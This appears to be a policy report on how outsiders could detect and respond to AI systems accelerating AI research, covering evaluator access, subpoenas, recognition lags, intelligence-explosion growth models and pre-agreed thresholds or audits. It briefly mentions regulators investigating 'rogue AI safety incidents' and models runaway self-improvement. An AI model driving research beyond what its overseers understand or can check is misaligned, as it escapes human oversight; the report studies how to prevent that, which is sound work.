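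In an earlier review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Because METR saw more of this evidence than the public did, it could point out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR also said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

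The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and wants Congress to see the full METR report and learn what else the company and Amodei know and what they "really think about this". Congress could use a subpoena to obtain internal forecasts and messages that no company would volunteer, and the committee that issued it would decide how much to publish. The documents would be better evidence of the past than of the present, since they describe what people believed when they wrote them.

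Government agencies already subpoena AI companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn over incidents involving its AI models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, then subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Because these inquiries are about incidents, they would turn up evidence on the speed of research only by chance.

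Anthropic has let evaluators see the most, so a subpoena to it alone might also lead other companies to conclude that it is safer to let nobody in. Congress could reduce that problem by sending the same demand to OpenAI and Google.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The objection is serious even for people who don't care about the company's profits, because publishing information to help monitor an acceleration in AI research would itself speed up that research if it revealed a method that let every rival train models twice as efficiently.

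Publishing a ratio gives away much less than publishing a method, although some numbers do help rivals. A rival that reads "Our models improve 1.9 times as fast as before" does not learn how to do it. But a company that finds out a competitor has cut the cost of training by two-thirds knows that such a cut is possible and worth looking for. A second team with the same access as METR could check METR's reading of the hidden evidence without publishing any of it. Anthropic could also release the redacted passages after a year, when most of the methods would be old.

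Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private checking is enough. She argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. The same applies to acceleration, because METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analysed the scores, and researchers can settle such choices only by arguing over shared data. A second private team would help establish what happened at Anthropic, but would help less in deciding how everyone should measure acceleration.

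Outside evaluators also give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) had already described six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a few people even within the organisation. Working on Anthropic's own hardware should lower the risk further if the most sensitive data stays there.

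Assessments of this kind need few staff by the companies' standards. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks. An assessment of that size every quarter at four companies would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or roughly ten full-time evaluators, plus the time of the researchers they interview. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It may be harder to find ten people who understand frontier training well enough to question a company's account of it, hold no shares in the company and turn down its job offers.

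## The argument that recognition will come too late

Even a well-staffed team of evaluators needs time to reach a finding, and other people need time to accept it. Some people doubt that this can ever happen soon enough to be useful. Their argument has four premises:

1. Early signs of an acceleration fit several explanations.
2. Observers agree on what is happening only after a lag.
3. Automated research may speed up a great deal within that lag.
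4. Useful responses have to wait until people agree.

If all four are true, recognition will come too late, meaning that by the time people have agreed and responded, their response will no longer work.

### Why rival views survive the same evidence

In *When AI Builds AI*, their report on CSET's 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation. The last column below is mostly inferred from how each picture works.

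| Picture | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research and speeds it up 10-fold, then 100-fold | Each speed-up comes sooner than the last, without extra compute |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the gains are too small to drive further gains | Automation keeps rising while progress levels off |
| Bottleneck | AI takes over some tasks, and the rest set the pace | People spend their time on the same few tasks |
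| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | Researchers' jobs keep changing |

All four begin with AI doing more of the work and research going somewhat faster. Each side can also explain away awkward evidence. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI took over more research tasks, the first group replied that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so progress would soon stall.

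The same thing happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos scored above the trend. Todd suggested that the result might have been a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up after a period of low scores. He also suggested that the company might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. Even colleagues with the same data can disagree, as Kwa and others at METR did about what an eightfold rise in code implies.

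Ambiguous evidence resolves disagreement slowly. In a simple example, one observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an acceleration is under way, and another thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both then see something that is twice as likely if the acceleration is under way as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they should move to 89 and 33 percent, which leaves them almost as far apart as before. The sceptic needs five such observations to reach 89 percent. If one arrives every two months, that takes ten months, or longer if several share a source of error.

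But some observations separate the explanations much better than others. Scores from later models made a fluke less likely, and METR's access to Anthropic's data let it rule out faster growth in training compute. Both happened within about seven months of Mythos. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra would like to know what fraction of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed. That fraction is more informative than the share of code AI wrote, because it shows whether people have left that part of the process altogether.

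It also helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers this question in August and September 2025 (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Several mentioned the length of tasks that AI can complete, and one wondered when it would reach 40 hours. Another suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. By November 2026, METR had measured task lengths of about a working week, and Cotra had estimated a roughly tenfold uplift at Anthropic.

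Neither result ended the debate, because the tasks came from a test and the uplift was a rough estimate. A milestone settles more if people also agree beforehand on how to measure it. The first premise is therefore true of the early months of an acceleration, but the ambiguity shrinks as evidence accumulates.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in a 2017 essay that people would remain divided almost until artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) arrived. He noted that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later. People outside the leading projects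 were even further behind, and some prominent intellectuals still called powered flight impossible four years after it had happened.

Yudkowsky thought embarrassment would make the delay worse. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but when students were in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. If each group member had independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in 98 percent of groups. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people looking to others for a reaction and seeing them trying to appear calm. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs, but none that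 would work like a fire alarm.

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people don't need an alarm in this sense, even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even when a fire alarm rang as well. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each makes it easier for the next to speak up.

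Grace gives examples of people acting on dangers before the evidence was beyond dispute. In the 1970s, a few biologists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Some scientists opposed them to the end, but the concern spread and led to a meeting about it at Asilomar in California. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned some uses of them.

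These examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they act quickly. Governments signed the main ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report. Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish slows people down. Her reply therefore weakens the claim that action has to wait for agreement more than it weakens the claim that agreement comes late.

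Yudkowsky's cases are an imperfect guide too. Wright and Fermi were predicting whether and when something new would work, whereas people who study AI research in 2026 are trying to measure the speed of something already happening, which is easier. Yudkowsky also chose cases in which the invention came sooner than expected, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" about things that really were that far off.

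Even when a change has been measured, social divisions can delay agreement about it. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with their managers' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group had reason to discount the other, since believers tend to join the companies, which gain from impressing investors, and academics have less direct experience of the newest models. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random.

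The second premise therefore looks sound, although the lag has ranged from thirteen months at Anthropic to five years for productivity in the 1990s.

### How much progress a lag hides

If AI progress doubles in speed and then stays at the new pace, a one-year lag hides two years of progress at the old pace. If the pace itself keeps doubling, a longer lag hides far more. Suppose progress begins at the old pace and its speed doubles every six months. After T years, the total in years' worth of old progress is

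(4^T − 1) / ln 4,

which is about 2.2 after one year and 10.8 after two. The table compares this with slower kinds of acceleration.

| Recognition lag | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 years' worth | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

A single immediate doubling hides the most during the first six months. Continued acceleration becomes much worse than a single doubling only when the lag is well over a year.

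A pace that keeps rising is also easier to detect. We can apply the earlier monthly CUSUM example, with one false alarm per 100 months, to the last column. If each month's gain matches the trend exactly, the test raises an alarm in the ninth month. By then, AI has made 1.3 years' worth of progress and is advancing 2.8 times as fast as before. People would have to ignore or dispute a strengthening signal for another fifteen months to miss 10.8 years' worth. That could still happen if the best models were secret or the tests could no longer measure their progress.

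Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how progress might speed up once AI does all of the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In their model, better software acts like a larger research staff, while new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to

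A^(1.40 − 1.01) = A^0.39.

The 1.40 represents how strongly extra research labour raises the rate of progress, and the 1.01 represents how quickly ideas become harder to find. Because the first number is larger, progress speeds up, with each doubling of software quality taking about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

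Most of that progress comes near the end. The first twelve months contain fewer than four doublings, or about 1.4 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next five months contain more than five doublings, or about two years' worth. In this model, people who recognized the acceleration after a year would have missed fairly little of the progress but would have very little time left to respond.

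There are several reasons to expect a slower process. The model relies on estimates from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the data are also consistent with values at which progress would slow down after full automation. Those data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to better methods may have come from more computing power.

Compute could also limit the experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. Their estimate depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better software alone probably cannot cause an intelligence explosion, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider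 this question unresolved.

Some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, so a company that trained its models one after another could complete at most four such runs a year. It could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained.

AI may also run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, picking goes much faster at first, but people still have to climb for the rest. An early acceleration in research could fade in the same way.

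Two economists discuss such limits in a note for METR (2026). They helped develop the model that Naam used to argue that feedback was still weak. They found none of the evidence for the limits overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. The third premise is only that research *may* speed up a great deal, so the limits do not refute it. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which already supports a modest version of the premise. But the version in which people miss a decade of progress depends on feedback that nobody has yet observed.

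### Deciding before the evidence is in

People can agree on what to do if AI research speeds up while still disagreeing about whether it will. A sceptic gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if research speeds up. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments prepare this way, for example by writing emergency plans and working out how to pause particular research in data centres, and put the plans into effect as evidence arrives.

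Preparation could save more time than better measurement. Suppose people need 13 months to recognize that the pace of AI progress has doubled, as Anthropic did, and a new law then takes effect 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI Act would. Over those 31 months, AI makes more than five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Halving the recognition lag would reduce that by about 13 months' worth, while having the law ready beforehand would reduce it by 36.

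Grace notes another advantage of making rules in advance. Someone who writes an evacuation policy long before any fire doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow it are only doing what they are supposed to do. Such a policy works as a kind of fire alarm, and people could create one for AI.

An alarm that people set to go off early will sometimes be false. If an unnecessary response costs C and a necessary one prevents a loss of B, it is worth acting when the probability of a real acceleration is above

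C / (C + B).

People should act at a 5 percent probability that AI research is being automated if acting would prevent 19 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, but wait for 50 percent if the two harms are equal. Evidence from Ho and colleagues' detection method might raise the probability from 20 to 40 percent, which would justify extra reporting or safety tests but perhaps not a long halt in training. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds, with less disruptive responses at the lower ones.

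This formula leaves out how false alarms affect people's response to later alarms. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that by the last she was fairly unconcerned about fire. A company or government that had already halted research for two false alarms would find it harder to halt it a third time.

It is also hard to choose what should trigger a response. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether to set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from companies or governments. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but hard to measure. Another researcher worried that limits would hold back useful work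 if set too early and be useless if set too late. Some of the sceptics preferred mandatory reporting.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that measures of automation provide no clear stopping point. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has said what level would make it limit the work. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for the overall pace, but the dispute over whether 1.97 counted as 2 shows how hard that threshold is to apply.

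They propose testing whether people still understand the research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the team responsible without letting it use AI. The team would need a thorough understanding of the design but would not have to explain everything a model does. If the team failed, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until the team could explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release.

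Such an audit could stop work even if nobody agreed on how fast AI was improving. But a team could pass the audit by understanding all its work and still be part of a dangerous acceleration. Someone would also have to choose the pass mark, which could be as contentious as choosing a threshold for the pace of improvement.

A threshold helps only if people believe the announcement that someone has crossed it. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra doubts that a small government agency could interpret confidential data quickly enough or use it to raise a credible alarm. She wants companies to publish their highest internal test scores at regular intervals, whether or not they plan to release the models.

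The premise that useful responses have to wait for agreement is the weakest of the four. California passed a law on AI risks while experts still disagreed about acceleration, and a company can add safeguards without persuading its rivals. The premise is much stronger for a joint slowdown, which depends on common knowledge. Companies or countries could settle the terms beforehand, but they would still need to trust whoever judged that the slowdown should begin.
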